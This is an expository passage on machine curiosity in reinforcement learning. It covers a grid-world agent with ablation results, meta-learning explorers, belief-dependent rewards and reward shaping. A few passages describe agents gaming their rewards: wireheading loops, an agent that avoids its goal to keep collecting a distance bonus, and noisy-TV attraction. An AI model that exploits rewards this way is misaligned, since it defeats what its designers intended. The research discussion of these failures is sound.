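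The five properties also do not determine how much reward the agent would give up for its answer, so a designer would still have to choose that amount, just as they would choose the weight on a bonus.

### Where the question comes from

Psychologists disagree about what makes a person curious about one unknown and not another. Berlyne thought the trigger was conflict, which arises when an observation prompts incompatible responses and the person lacks the information to choose between them. Others think the person must feel that the answer is within reach, or must observe something that does not make sense. Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, argue that signs of a chance to learn something useful have better empirical support as triggers than novelty does. Ady and colleagues conclude that nobody yet understands precisely which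 situations make people curious.

Some programs can produce candidates. Cecilia's rules generate several open questions from one box. IMAGINE, by Cédric Colas and colleagues (2020), makes up new goals by recombining familiar parts of language, much as a reader combines "dark", "fluid" and "wall". Choosing among the candidates is harder, because a learner faces far more unknowns than it could pursue. Ady and colleagues hand-wrote the rule their simple agent uses to recognise a known unknown. The agent at the lever machine also asks about C's card only because somebody gave it that question.

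## An experimental agent that pursues answers

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with three of their five properties: directedness, cessation when satisfied and voluntary exposure. They left out transience and coherent long-term learning. The agent moves around a grid of squares that represents the reader's neighbourhood. One square is the bookstore, where the agent becomes curious, and each visit there sends it to another square for the answer.

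### The algorithm

The agent keeps two value estimates for every square. The lasting value $V$ changes slowly throughout the run, while the temporary value $V_{\text{curious}}$ matters only when the agent is curious.

The program, Algorithm 1, starts with every value at zero and repeats these steps:

1. If the agent's current square makes it curious, a component called the curiosity recogniser picks a target, which is the square that holds the answer.
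2. The program sets up a temporary reward of −1 for each move the agent makes from any square except the target, and 0 for a move from the target.
3. It works out the temporary values by value iteration. This method repeatedly replaces each square's value with the best available sum of reward and discounted next value, until the numbers settle.
4. If there is a target, the agent moves to the reachable square with the highest temporary value. If there is none, it usually moves to the one with the highest lasting value, but one time in five it chooses a move at random. It breaks ties at random.
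5. The program updates the lasting value of the square the agent has just left.
6. If the agent has reached the target, the program deletes the target and resets all temporary values to zero.

Directedness comes from the fourth step and cessation from the sixth. Voluntary exposure depends on the fifth, where Ady and colleagues changed the usual learning rule. When the agent moves from square $x$ to square $x'$ and receives extrinsic reward $R$, the program calculates

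$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \big[V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)\big]$$

and adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(x)$, where the step size $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9. Without $V_{\text{curious}}(x)$, this is the standard rule. The temporary values are negative, so subtracting them raises the lasting value of every square the agent leaves while it is curious.

On the first trip, with the same discount rate of 0.9, a square one move from the target has a temporary value of −1, and a square two moves away has −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The bookstore is four moves from the target, so its temporary value is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about −3.44. All lasting values are still zero and there is no extrinsic reward, so $\delta$ is 3.44 and the bookstore's lasting value rises by 0.034.

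| Moves from the target | Temporary value | Lasting value gained on the first trip |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the bookstore) | −3.44 | 0.034 |
| 3 | −2.71 | 0.027 |
| 2 | −1.90 | 0.019 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.010 |
| 0 (the target) | 0 | 0 |

The target gains nothing because the program clears the temporary values before the agent moves on. The published pseudocode differs slightly from the equation for the temporary reward in that it doesn't penalize the last move to the target, which would make the bookstore's temporary value −2.71. The equation fits the reported results better, because it predicts the value of 0.0003 that a square next to the bookstore gained when the agent first came back.

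Ady and colleagues say they chose this rule more from intuition than from theory. They wanted the agent to prefer the place where questions arise. Rewarding it for reaching the target might instead have given it a lasting attraction to places where it had already found answers.

### The bookstore grid

The first experiment used a grid of 11 by 11 squares with the bookstore in the centre. Each visit to the bookstore produced a target in one of nine squares in the second row from the top, all four moves away. The agent could stay where it was or move up, diagonally up, left or right. Ady and colleagues ruled out downward moves to make the agent's routes easier to see, and report that other movement rules gave similar results. If the agent went off the top, it reappeared in the middle of the bottom row, at a square they call the junction and compare to the reader's home. The grid had no extrinsic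 reward. They ran 30 trials of 5,000 steps, each starting at the bookstore.

In the trial they describe in detail, the agent went straight to its first target and then wandered until it came across the bookstore again at step 16. This return gave the square it had just left a lasting value of 0.0003 (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.034). If the agent reaches that square on a later trip, it will tend to step into the bookstore, and the square it visited before that one will gain a little value in turn. Each return adds only one square to this trail of valued squares, so it takes at least four returns for a square next to the junction to gain value.

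By the end of the trials, the bookstore had the highest lasting value on the grid, and the targets' values had stayed close to zero. The agent's visits were concentrated between the junction and the bookstore. The bookstore's value rose more slowly as it grew, because the rule subtracts the value a square already has.

The shortest round trip takes 11 moves: four to the target, two over the top edge to the junction, and five back to the bookstore. An agent that always took this route could reach 455 targets in a trial. The experimental agent averaged 362.9, or about 80 per cent of that maximum, according to *Specific Machine Curiosity* (Ady, 2023), a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiment. The agent lost some time learning the way back and some to the random moves it made when it was not curious.

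This result led Ady and colleagues to hypothesize that people learn to prefer uncertainty. The experiment is not evidence about people, though, because the agent learned its preference from a rule its designers wrote to produce one.

### Larger grids

Ady and colleagues then tried a wide grid of 11 by 101 squares and a tall one of 101 by 11, again running 30 trials of 5,000 steps on each. The bookstore had the highest lasting value at the end of every trial, but the agent did not always return to it.

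On the wide grid, some possible target squares also gained value, because the agent passed through them on the way to other targets. This did little harm while the agent kept returning to the junction. But in one arrangement, Ady and colleagues removed the junction, so that an agent going off the top reappeared at the bottom in the column it was heading for. In one trial of this arrangement, the agent visited the bookstore only twice. After the second visit it went to a target on the left, then spent most of the trial in the area it had crossed on the way, because those squares had gained value during the trip.

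The agent should eventually lose interest in such an area, but the learning rule makes this very slow. Suppose a square and its neighbours all have the same lasting value $v$. A visit without curiosity changes the square's value by 0.01 × (0.9$v$ − $v$), a loss of one thousandth, so halving the value would take almost 700 visits.

On the tall grid, Ady and colleagues put the bookstore either five rows above the junction or halfway up. A full cycle takes at least 101 moves in both cases, but the agent learned faster with the bookstore near the junction. When the bookstore was halfway up, the agent missed it more often and could not go back, because it could not move down. They conclude that a learner of this kind needs to come across curiosity-inducing situations often, and suggest that the recogniser may need a low threshold for making the agent curious.

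### Removing one property at a time

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system to see what changes. Ady and colleagues did this for each of the three properties on the original grid. They also tested one version without the temporary reward and another with a positive reward in its place. The averages in the table come from the thesis.

| Version of the agent | Targets reached in 5,000 steps |
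|---|---|
| Complete agent | 362.9 |
| Positive temporary reward | 368.3 |
| No voluntary exposure (standard learning rule) | 54.2 |
| No temporary reward (random movement) | 22.3 |
| No directedness | 1.2 |
| No cessation | 1, then 4,996 repeat visits |

The agent without cessation walked to its first target in four moves and stayed there for the remaining 4,996 steps, because the target had the highest temporary value and the program never deleted it. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm sets directedness and cessation directly, without learning. The complete agent did have to learn the way back to the bookstore. The agent without voluntary exposure still went straight to each target but found the bookstore again only by chance. It reached more than twice as many targets as an agent moving at random. The complete agent, with its learned preference for the bookstore, reached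 almost seven times as many targets as the agent without voluntary exposure.

Without directedness, the agent did much worse than random movement, and in nearly half the trials it never reached a target. It followed its lasting values even when it was curious, and the learning rule kept raising the value of the squares it passed through, so it settled into a loop of familiar squares. Ady and colleagues liken this to wireheading, in which an agent triggers its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage.

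The failure reveals a weakness in the rule itself, which adds value wherever the agent spends time with an unanswered question. Directed movement limits the problem in the complete agent by getting it to each target quickly, but doesn't eliminate it, as the agent that got stuck on the wide grid shows.

The positive version gave a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, and it added the temporary value to the lasting value instead of subtracting it. Closer squares still had higher temporary values, so the agent had reason to take the same routes. When both versions started with the same sequence of random numbers, they behaved identically for 1,071 steps. Treating curiosity as a penalty or a reward made no noticeable difference for this program.

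The positive version also adds more value to squares near the target, whereas the original adds more to squares far away. The bookstore gained value in both versions, and the targets did not. This suggests that the bookstore's higher value comes mainly from repetition, because the agent passes through it in every cycle but takes different routes from there to the nine possible targets.

### Where the answers come from

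The main limit of the experiment is that the agent has little to work out. The recogniser is an oracle that determines when the agent is curious and identifies the square that holds the answer. The agent also has a perfect map of where every move leads. With this help, the goal of finding something out becomes the goal of reaching that square.

The target squares contain nothing that answers a question, and the program doesn't record what the agent has found out. The agent moves the way a courier would if they collected random addresses from a depot. It makes about 363 visits to nine possible targets in a trial, so it goes to each one about 40 times, supposedly for a new answer each time.

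Algorithm 1 could not represent the question about the card behind lever C. The lever machine has only one environment state, so no other state can be the target. A designer would have to split that state in two, according to whether the agent has seen the card, and the map would then include part of what the agent knows.

The experiment also leaves out the conflict between curiosity and reward. While the agent has a target, it chooses its moves using only the temporary values, so it would ignore any extrinsic reward along the way. Ady and colleagues leave balancing the two to future work.

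Other researchers have since built systems that do without some of this help, though none of these systems extends Algorithm 1.

#### The question

An agent without an oracle has to notice that it doesn't know something and describe what is missing. Ady argues that it should be able to ask about things it has experienced, such as whether the bookstore floor still makes the noise it made last week, and things it has never experienced, such as what lies under the floorboard.

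*Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) describes a way to generate questions in Battleship, a game about finding ships hidden on a grid. The method writes questions as short programs that can run on any arrangement of ships, and scores them by expected information gain. A yes-or-no question can provide at most one bit. Asking for the top-left corner of the red ship would provide four bits if that corner were equally likely to be in any of 16 squares.

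*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) has people and language models play a version of Battleship in which they can't ask for the position of every ship at once. Players have to decide when to ask and when to act on what they know. The rules specify what there is to find out, so when an agent asks, it only has to choose among questions about the ships.

In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), a language-model agent writes its own open questions about how its environment works. The answers are supposed to be able to affect the agent's next action, which makes the questions closer to the reward-seeking agent's than to idle curiosity. The system looks for answers in records of earlier steps and trains the model on those answers, so the agent doesn't have to go anywhere to find them.

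In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks for outside information when it is uncertain about an app it has not seen before, and uses what it finds to write a reference card for that app. The agent's own uncertainty triggers its curiosity in place of the oracle's signal, but the designers decided in advance where it should look.

#### The location of the answer

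An agent without a given target needs some idea of where the answer might be, a way to recognise it, and the ability to change its plan. Ady and colleagues point out that a learner can never have a perfect model that includes the thing it is curious about, because then there would be nothing left to find out. The learner has to make its best guess and adapt as it goes.

*Enter the Mind Palace* (2025) addresses part of this problem for a robot that answers questions about a house, though a user still supplies the questions. A language model judges whether the robot has seen enough to answer. If not, the model names the objects or places to look for. When someone asks what they could use to make tea, the model is instructed to look for "something that can be used to make tea" rather than a kettle, because the contents of the house are still unknown. This comes close to an inostensible concept,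 because the description refers to an object the robot has not identified.

#### The map

Ady and colleagues note that their agent could learn its map from experience. Ady argues in a thesis that specific curiosity needs a model of the world, or some similar way to simulate it, because without one an agent could not plan to observe something far away.

In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a language-model agent first explores its environment for a limited number of steps, without a task or a particular question to guide it. It then writes a summary of what it has learned, which can include the layout, the available items and how its tools work.

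*OPINE-World* (2026) comes closer to the planning in Algorithm 1. Its agent plays games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must discover the rules themselves. The agent builds an executable model of each game, checks it by replaying what has happened so far, and uses it to plan efficient routes to informative states. It prioritizes either exploring or using what it knows, depending on how sound its plan is.

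A learned map can be wrong, and Algorithm 1 cannot handle a map that shows no route to the target. Every square would then have a temporary value of −10, the discounted total of the penalties for moving forever without arriving. Because all squares would look equally good, the agent would wander at random, raising the lasting value of the squares it passed through. It can drop a question only by reaching the target, so it would need transience, which Ady and colleagues left out, in order to stop.

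## What repeats in the world and what does not repeat in knowledge

The agent in the bookstore grid keeps a lasting value for each square because it will come back to those squares. Ady and colleagues argue that knowledge is different, because it does not help a learner to think of going back to what it used to know. This is part of their case against intrinsic rewards, which teach an agent to value the places where it learned something.

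### Learning from another visit

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, judging how an action turned out so that they can choose better the next time they are in the same state. Ady and colleagues give the example of a rat in a box with a lever and a light. When the light is on, pulling the lever produces chocolate, and when the light is off, nothing happens. Suppose the rat counts a piece of chocolate as 1, starts with estimates of zero and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. Its estimate for pulling the lever with the light on is 0.65 after ten pulls and 0.88 after twenty. Each pull improves the estimate because it is another sample of what the lever does when the light is on.

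Ady and colleagues accept that the exact same situation is unlikely to recur in a large world. The rat may be hungrier than last time, or sitting in a different corner. But the light is a repeatable feature, a recognisable part of the environment state that recurs, and the rat needs only the light to predict the chocolate.

A curious learner is trying to change its knowledge state. The reader of a mystery novel, for example, wants to go from not knowing who the killer is to knowing. Actions can change a knowledge state just as they can change an environment state, but once the reader has learned the killer's name, they can't find it out again. Ady and colleagues add that forgetting does not return a learner to its earlier knowledge state. A reader who has forgotten the name may still remember the victim, the detective and having read the book. If an agent attached a high value to the last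 page because it learned something there, it would return to that page even though it had nothing left to learn from it.

### The creaking floorboard

Some questions require going back to the same spot, such as whether the customer's own weight made the bookshop floorboard creak. Ady and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the ones here are assumed. Suppose the board creaks on 90 per cent of steps if the customer's weight is the cause. If it is not, the old building still creaks at the right moment on 30 per cent of steps. After the first creak, the customer thinks the two explanations equally likely.

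A creak is three times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, so each creak triples the odds in favor of the first, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. For the first test step, the expected information gain is total uncertainty minus noise, or 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits.

| Test step | Belief before the step that weight is the cause | Expected gain | Belief after a creak |
|---|---|---|---|
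| 1 | 0.50 | 0.296 bits | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.239 bits | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.124 bits | 0.964 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.050 bits | 0.988 |

The place and the action are the same in every row, and only the knowledge state differs. A customer who wants to be 95 per cent sure stops after the third creak. An agent that recorded only its position and action could not tell when to stop. If it learned from the first step that stepping on the board gives 0.296 bits of information, its estimate for the fourth step would be about six times too high.

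Ady and colleagues explain that the customer wants to learn a pattern across many steps, not the result of any one step. The right way to learn it is therefore to repeat the same action, and each repetition leads to a different knowledge state. A decaying bonus also brings an agent back several times, but the designer sets the rate of decay without knowing which question the agent is trying to answer.

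### Signposts

Ady and colleagues still want a curious agent to learn about repeatable features, for two reasons. First, some features show where questions tend to arise. The label on a "Mysteries" shelf stays the same as the books change, so a reader who knows what it means can find a new question in a shop they have never visited. Second, an agent needs such features to plan how to get an answer. Someone who has read a few detective novels knows to look for the killer's name near the end.

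Their grid experiment tests only the first use, with a single square that always raises a question. Most of the evidence on the second comes from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks to learn a new one quickly. The motive predates this method. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014), a survey of how agents choose what to learn, describes research on robots that start with a period of learning for its own sake, which the researchers justify as preparation for a wide range of later problems. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (2018) explicitly adds that an agent that will face many tasks can use the earlier ones to learn how to explore the later ones.

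*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested this with actual signposts. In one grid world, four coloured buses each go to a stop near a different goal, and the destinations change from problem to problem. The agent has one episode, or run, of 20 steps to explore, and in the next it has to reach a goal the program picks. Touching a map shows the agent all the destinations. There are 24 possible arrangements, so the map gives about 4.6 bits of information, as much as riding three of the buses, since the agent can then work out where the fourth goes.

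Liu and colleagues' agent, DREAM, learned to go to the map first. Two other methods, which learned only from the reward they eventually earned, never did. Liu and colleagues explain this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Reading the map brings no reward until the agent knows how to use the information, and the agent cannot learn to use it without reading the map.

DREAM avoids this difficulty because it is told during training which problem it is facing. It learns a short code for each problem that keeps only the information it needs to do well. It then learns to explore by getting a reward for each step that helps it work out the code from what it has seen, minus a small penalty for time. This rewards information gain, but only about facts that have been useful in earlier problems. In another version of the grid, Liu and colleagues added grey buses that never helped the agent reach a goal. DREAM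 ignored them, but when the researchers removed the part that discards irrelevant facts, the agent wasted its exploration on the grey buses.

DREAM also learned to check every fridge in a kitchen before cooking, and to walk round a barrier in a three-dimensional room to read a sign that gave the colour of the object to collect. The other methods never learned to read the sign and avoided all the objects, because picking up the wrong one lost a point. The kitchen is the weaker test of whether DREAM's exploration carries over to new problems, because the researchers kept back only one of the 64 possible arrangements of food for testing.

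An agent that has seen many tasks can also learn that watching a noisy TV never helps. In an example from *MetaCURE* (2020), one region of a flat world gives off random signals unrelated to the task. The method's intrinsic reward subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew its task. Late in training, the agent stops exploring the noisy region.

Researchers have extended the method to language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) explains that in navigation tasks, such training should teach an agent to gather information and locate the target in the first episode, then go straight to it in the second. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even an agent that balances exploration and reward perfectly typically does worse at first than one that already knows the task, because it still has to gather information.

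These agents learned where to find answers to questions their tasks had already set, but none learned to seek out places where new questions arise. The grid experiment is therefore still the only support for the "Mysteries" shelf.

### Whether a knowledge state can come back

The four-lever example is the strongest case for Ady and colleagues' claim. The environment state never changes, but as the agent learns about B and C, it passes through at most three belief states and never returns to any of them. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) similarly treats a new task that the agent is learning as a single hidden state that never changes.

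Noisy evidence complicates the claim, because it can return an agent to an earlier degree of belief even when the fact is fixed. Suppose that the board creaks on 10 per cent of steps, instead of 30, when the customer's weight is not the cause. A creak then multiplies the odds by nine and a silence divides them by nine, so one of each puts the customer back at exactly even odds. The customer remembers taking two steps, but that memory has no bearing on the question. If the customer kept stepping for ever, the chance of returning to even odds at least once would be one in five. With the original 30 per cent, no mixture of creaks and silences gives exactly even odds, but two creaks and a silence come close, giving a probability of 56 per cent that the customer's weight is the cause.

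These returns eventually run out, because the fact is fixed and the evidence settles it. The customer starts with one bit of uncertainty, so they can expect to gain at most one bit in total, however many steps they take.

A fact that keeps changing has no such limit. For example, someone might flip the switch of a lamp in another room with a probability of 10 per cent every minute. An agent looks in and sees the lamp on. A minute later it should be 90 per cent sure that the lamp is still on, after five minutes 66 per cent, and after twenty minutes barely more than 50 per cent. A second look at that point gives almost a full bit of information. If the agent sees the lamp on again, its belief is the same as after the first look and will fade in the same way.

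The idea of returning to a knowledge state is useful here because the agent can learn a routine for that state, such as looking again whenever its confidence falls below 70 per cent. Ady and colleagues recognise that an agent in a changing world has to go back and check, and they credit Sutton's Dyna-Q+ with doing so. But they don't apply this point to their claim about knowledge.

Some changes are regular enough to learn in advance. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes an intrinsic reward trained over many simulated lifetimes in which the task's rewards swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward came to anticipate the swap.

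An agent with limited memory can also return to an earlier state of knowledge. The simplified DQN described by Lu and colleagues drops its oldest experience whenever it needs room for a new one. An agent with ten bits of memory has only 1,024 possible knowledge states, so it must repeat one within 1,025 steps. A memory of any realistic size has too many possible states for this limit to matter, unless somebody erases the memory.

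Language models routinely return to an earlier state of knowledge. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, and what it learns during a task is held in its context, the text it is working from. Clearing the context puts the model back in exactly the state it was in before the task, with no memory of having forgotten anything. A model that had worked out the floorboard would start again at even odds, and the first step would again be worth 0.296 bits. If it had written its conclusion in a file, the knowledge would remain in the environment, where the model could find it as it would any other signpost.

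Ady and colleagues could reply that a full record of the agent's observations still never repeats, as long as nobody erases it. The agent that looked at the lamp twice knows that it was on at three o'clock and again at five. But by that standard environment states never repeat either, since no two moments share a date. For the environment, Ady and colleagues set exact repetition aside and rely on features that recur, and knowledge has such features too. "I don't know what is in these fridges" is true in every new kitchen, and DREAM learned what to do about it. The preference for bookstores also depends on a recurring condition, since the reader keeps becoming curious about something new.

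Meta-reinforcement learning makes states of ignorance recur by design. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that begin each task with a belief spread over many possible tasks and refine it until they are almost certain which one they have. The belief resets when the next task starts, so the agent can learn what to do in a state of ignorance by being in it thousands of times.

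Even without such resets, an agent can learn from knowledge states that never recur exactly, if it can generalise from similar ones. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) added to the agent's state the data used to compute its novelty bonus, such as the number of visits to each place. Visit counts only go up, so this makes the set of states much larger and exact repetition rarer. They expected a neural network to cope better with more states than with a bonus that changed for reasons missing from its input, and the agents did explore better.

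Only a narrower version of the argument holds. A learner gains nothing from no longer knowing a particular fixed fact. On average, information cannot lower the reward of an agent that plans exactly, so such an agent would never give up reward to forget, although an agent short of memory might discard one fact to make room for another. The same place can also be a different situation for an agent that has learned something since its last visit, and experimental evidence suggests that agents do better when they take this into account.

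That evidence comes from *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020). In one of its tests, a simulated robot has to find out whether its task is to run forwards or backwards. It gets no useful signal until it is well away from its starting point, where a single reward is enough to identify the task. If it went the wrong way, it has to turn round and run back past the start. The researchers gave the robot the correct belief at every step and varied only what earned it a novelty bonus during training.

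| What earned a novelty bonus | Average return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.0 |
| A new belief | −3.6 |
| A new place | 639 |
| A new combination of place and belief | 824 |

Rewarding new beliefs alone did not help, probably because the robot's belief could not change until it had travelled far enough, and nothing encouraged it to travel. Rewarding new places got the robot out of the starting area, but if it went the wrong way, it came back to the area without rewards and stayed there. With the combined bonus, the ground on the other side became novel as soon as the robot's belief changed, so it kept going.

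The same team's full method, HyperX, also had to learn its beliefs. In a grid of three rooms, a goal in the middle room unlocked a larger reward in an outer room. Finding that reward unlocked the largest one, back in the middle room. An agent with a bonus for new places found the second reward and stayed there, because it had already explored the middle room. HyperX went back, because it had not been in that room with its new knowledge. The researchers ran this test only three times.

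In another test, the agent had to find treasure hidden somewhere on a circle of tall grass. The treasure moved from task to task, and the agent started each task without knowing where it was. The agent could search the grass, or take a penalty to climb a mountain in the middle and see where the treasure was. The mountain stayed in the same place in every task. In all ten runs HyperX learned to climb the mountain, while the earlier methods always learned to search the grass.

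## Whether a goal about knowledge can be written as a reward

HyperX gives the agent a bonus for reaching a new combination of place and belief. A designer could reward any goal about knowledge in the same way. If the state includes what the agent knows, then finding out the colour of C's card moves the agent from one state to another, and the designer can reward that change. Ady and colleagues object that intrinsic rewards teach an agent to value the place where it learned something. Whether their objection holds depends on what the designer counts as the state and on what the agent does with the reward.

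### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Duff's agent plans over pairs of situation and belief, but its reward still comes from the environment. The immediate reward it expects for action $a$ under belief $b$ is an average over the states it thinks possible:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is what the action pays in that state. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, dropped this restriction and let $\rho$ be a function of the belief itself. One of their examples is

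$$\rho(b) = \log_2 |S| - H(b)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of possible states. With the four possible lever machines, this reward is 0 at the start, 1 once the agent knows either about B or about the card, and 2 once it knows both.

Some researchers argue that certain tasks need a reward that depends on what the agent knows. An agent searching for a hidden object knows the object's location once it has checked every place but one, even though it has never seen the object. A reward based only on the agent's current position and action cannot identify that moment. The designer could include the agent's whole history in the state, but the number of states would grow enormously.

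Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers often separate finding out from using, as when they send a robot to explore an area without knowing what it will find. This is their reply to the objection that information is always a means, so a properly stated problem would reward the agent for using it. Sometimes a designer can avoid a belief reward by rewarding a correct answer, as in medical diagnosis. If the lever machine had two extra actions, "red" and "blue", and gave a reward of 1 for naming the card correctly, an agent would expect 0.5 from guessing and 1 from answering after a look. The reward would again depend only on the machine and the action. But something has to check the answer, and some tasks, such as surveillance, never reach a final guess.

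Belief rewards can express curiosity about one question as well as a general drive to gain information. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) uses a reward of 1 whenever the probability the agent assigns to a visitor's most likely location exceeds a set level. A designer who applied this rule to the colour of the card would get an agent that pulls C and has no interest in B.

### The reward hypothesis

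Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, also stated in his textbook with Andrew Barto, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They treat a goal as preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between them.

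A goal can be written as a reward if the preferences that define it meet four conditions from the standard theory of rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of options and must not go round in a circle. Mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse the preference between them. If one history is better than a second, which is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. Each history $h$ then has a utility $u(h)$, and the reward for a step is the amount by which it raises the utility. This includes goals about knowledge because an agent's belief follows from its starting belief and its history. However, computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past.

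For the reward to depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues prove that a fifth condition is necessary. Every step $t$ must have a fixed reward $r(t)$ and a fixed discount $\gamma(t)$ such that putting the step in front of any history gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The goal of seeing C's card passes this test if it is the agent's only goal. The step that shows the card has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, which in effect ends the task, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. Once the agent also cares about payments, the combined goal fails the test. Looking at the card adds 1 to the value of a history of pulls of A but adds nothing if the history already includes a look, and no fixed reward and discount fit both cases.

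The bookshop customer's goal fails even on its own. The customer needs to hear three creaks in a row to be 95 per cent sure about the floorboard. A history with no creaks and a history with two are worth equally little, but adding a creak achieves the goal only in the second.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks have no suitable reward of this simple kind. In one of its examples, the agent should take different actions in two states, so the right action in one depends on its choice in the other. Similarly, whether the agent should look at the card depends on whether it has already looked. Adding memory to the state solves this. One extra digit is enough for the card, but the floorboard needs a running tally.

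Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, point out that an agent can always use its complete history as the state, but this generally gives no workable way to plan. So it is easy to show that a reward exists for a goal about knowledge, but harder to find a summary of the past that is small enough to use.

### Adding up the bits

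Suppose an agent's reward at each step is the fall in its entropy. Over $T$ steps, without discounting, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (H_{t-1} - H_t) = H_0 - H_T$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. An agent that learns about both B and the card collects two bits, whichever it learns first.

The sum works only if the agent also loses reward when it becomes less sure. On the floorboard where a silence exactly cancels a creak, the customer gains 0.53 bits from the first creak and loses 0.53 bits if a silence follows. Without the penalty, the customer would earn the 0.53 bits again for regaining lost confidence.

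The choice of reward matters more for the lamp in the other room. If the reward is the reduction in entropy, the total can never exceed one bit, because each rise in uncertainty between looks is subtracted. If the designer rewards only what each look reveals, the agent can earn almost a bit every twenty minutes forever. Researchers call both rewards information gain.

In *Active Learning of MDP Models*, the agent's goal is to know as much as possible about its environment after a fixed number of steps. A single reward at the end would express this goal, but a planner would then have to look ahead to the last step to find any reward. The paper instead rewards the agent at each step for the change in its knowledge. Without discounting, the two schemes lead to the same best plan.

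This is an example of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to guide an agent without changing its goal. The designer gives each state a potential $\phi$, a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds to every move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Over an endless run with $\gamma$ below 1, these rewards add up to $-\phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. They can speed up learning but don't change the best policy.

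In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, and hence on what it knows. They prove that an intrinsic reward is guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged in every Bayes-adaptive problem if and only if it is based on such a potential. A designer who wants an agent to value knowledge for its own sake therefore has to give up that guarantee.

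For example, suppose the agent at the lever machine has discovered that B is a dud, so it has only the colour of C's card left to learn, and its discount rate is 0.9. Its potential is minus its entropy, so the potential rises from −1 to 0 when the agent looks at the card.

| Total over an endless run | A every time | C once, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 6 | 5.4 |
| Reward of 1 per bit gained | 0 | 1 |
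| Shaping reward | 1 | 1 |

An agent that looks at the card gets a total of 6.4 under either reward. An agent that never looks gets 6 with the reward per bit and 7 with the shaping reward, so looking is better only with the reward per bit. The agent that never looks gets 0.1 from shaping at every step, which adds up to exactly what the other agent gets for looking, so raising the weight on the shaping reward does not change which choice is better. The reward per bit equals the shaping reward minus a penalty of 0.1 per step for each bit the agent still lacks, and the agent looks at the card to end that penalty.

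Lidayan and colleagues describe information gain as a shaping reward for the case without discounting. But in a run of fixed length, the potential at the last step does not cancel. After a hundred steps, a discount rate of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.003 per cent of its size, while without discounting it stays at full size. An undiscounted agent with ten pulls left would therefore look at the card.

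### Rewards that an agent can exploit

Most agents learn a policy for the environment rather than planning over their beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result for these agents. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls, an agent that maximises the combined reward ends up close to the best policy for the original reward, because eventually there is hardly any bonus left to collect. They tested this on a machine with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. With the number of different levers tried as the potential, the agent explored more than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarding lever. Another agent, given a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, kept switching between the rewarding lever and the useless ones.

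The simulated car in the valley was a clearer case of exploitation. When the bonus was the car's distance from the lowest point, the agent learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end both the episode and the bonus. When the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the agent reached the goal sooner than it did without a bonus.

Prediction error fails the condition because it rises whenever the agent turns to a noisy TV and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding improvements in the agent's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples, because watching random pictures cannot raise that accuracy indefinitely. They also count information gain as a safe reward, which is only roughly right because the potential falls whenever an observation leaves the agent less certain.

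### The price of a bit

A reward for knowledge needs a weight that sets how much it counts relative to other rewards. Researchers in active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats action and perception as parts of one process of inference, say that this weight follows from their theory. Their agents choose actions using a quantity called expected free energy, which combines how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences with how much information the agent expects to gain.

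Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove that in tasks where an agent makes observations and then commits to a choice, using expected free energy as the objective is the same as adding information gain to the reward. The weight on information gain is exactly 1 when information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). They present this weight as one a designer can derive instead of tuning.

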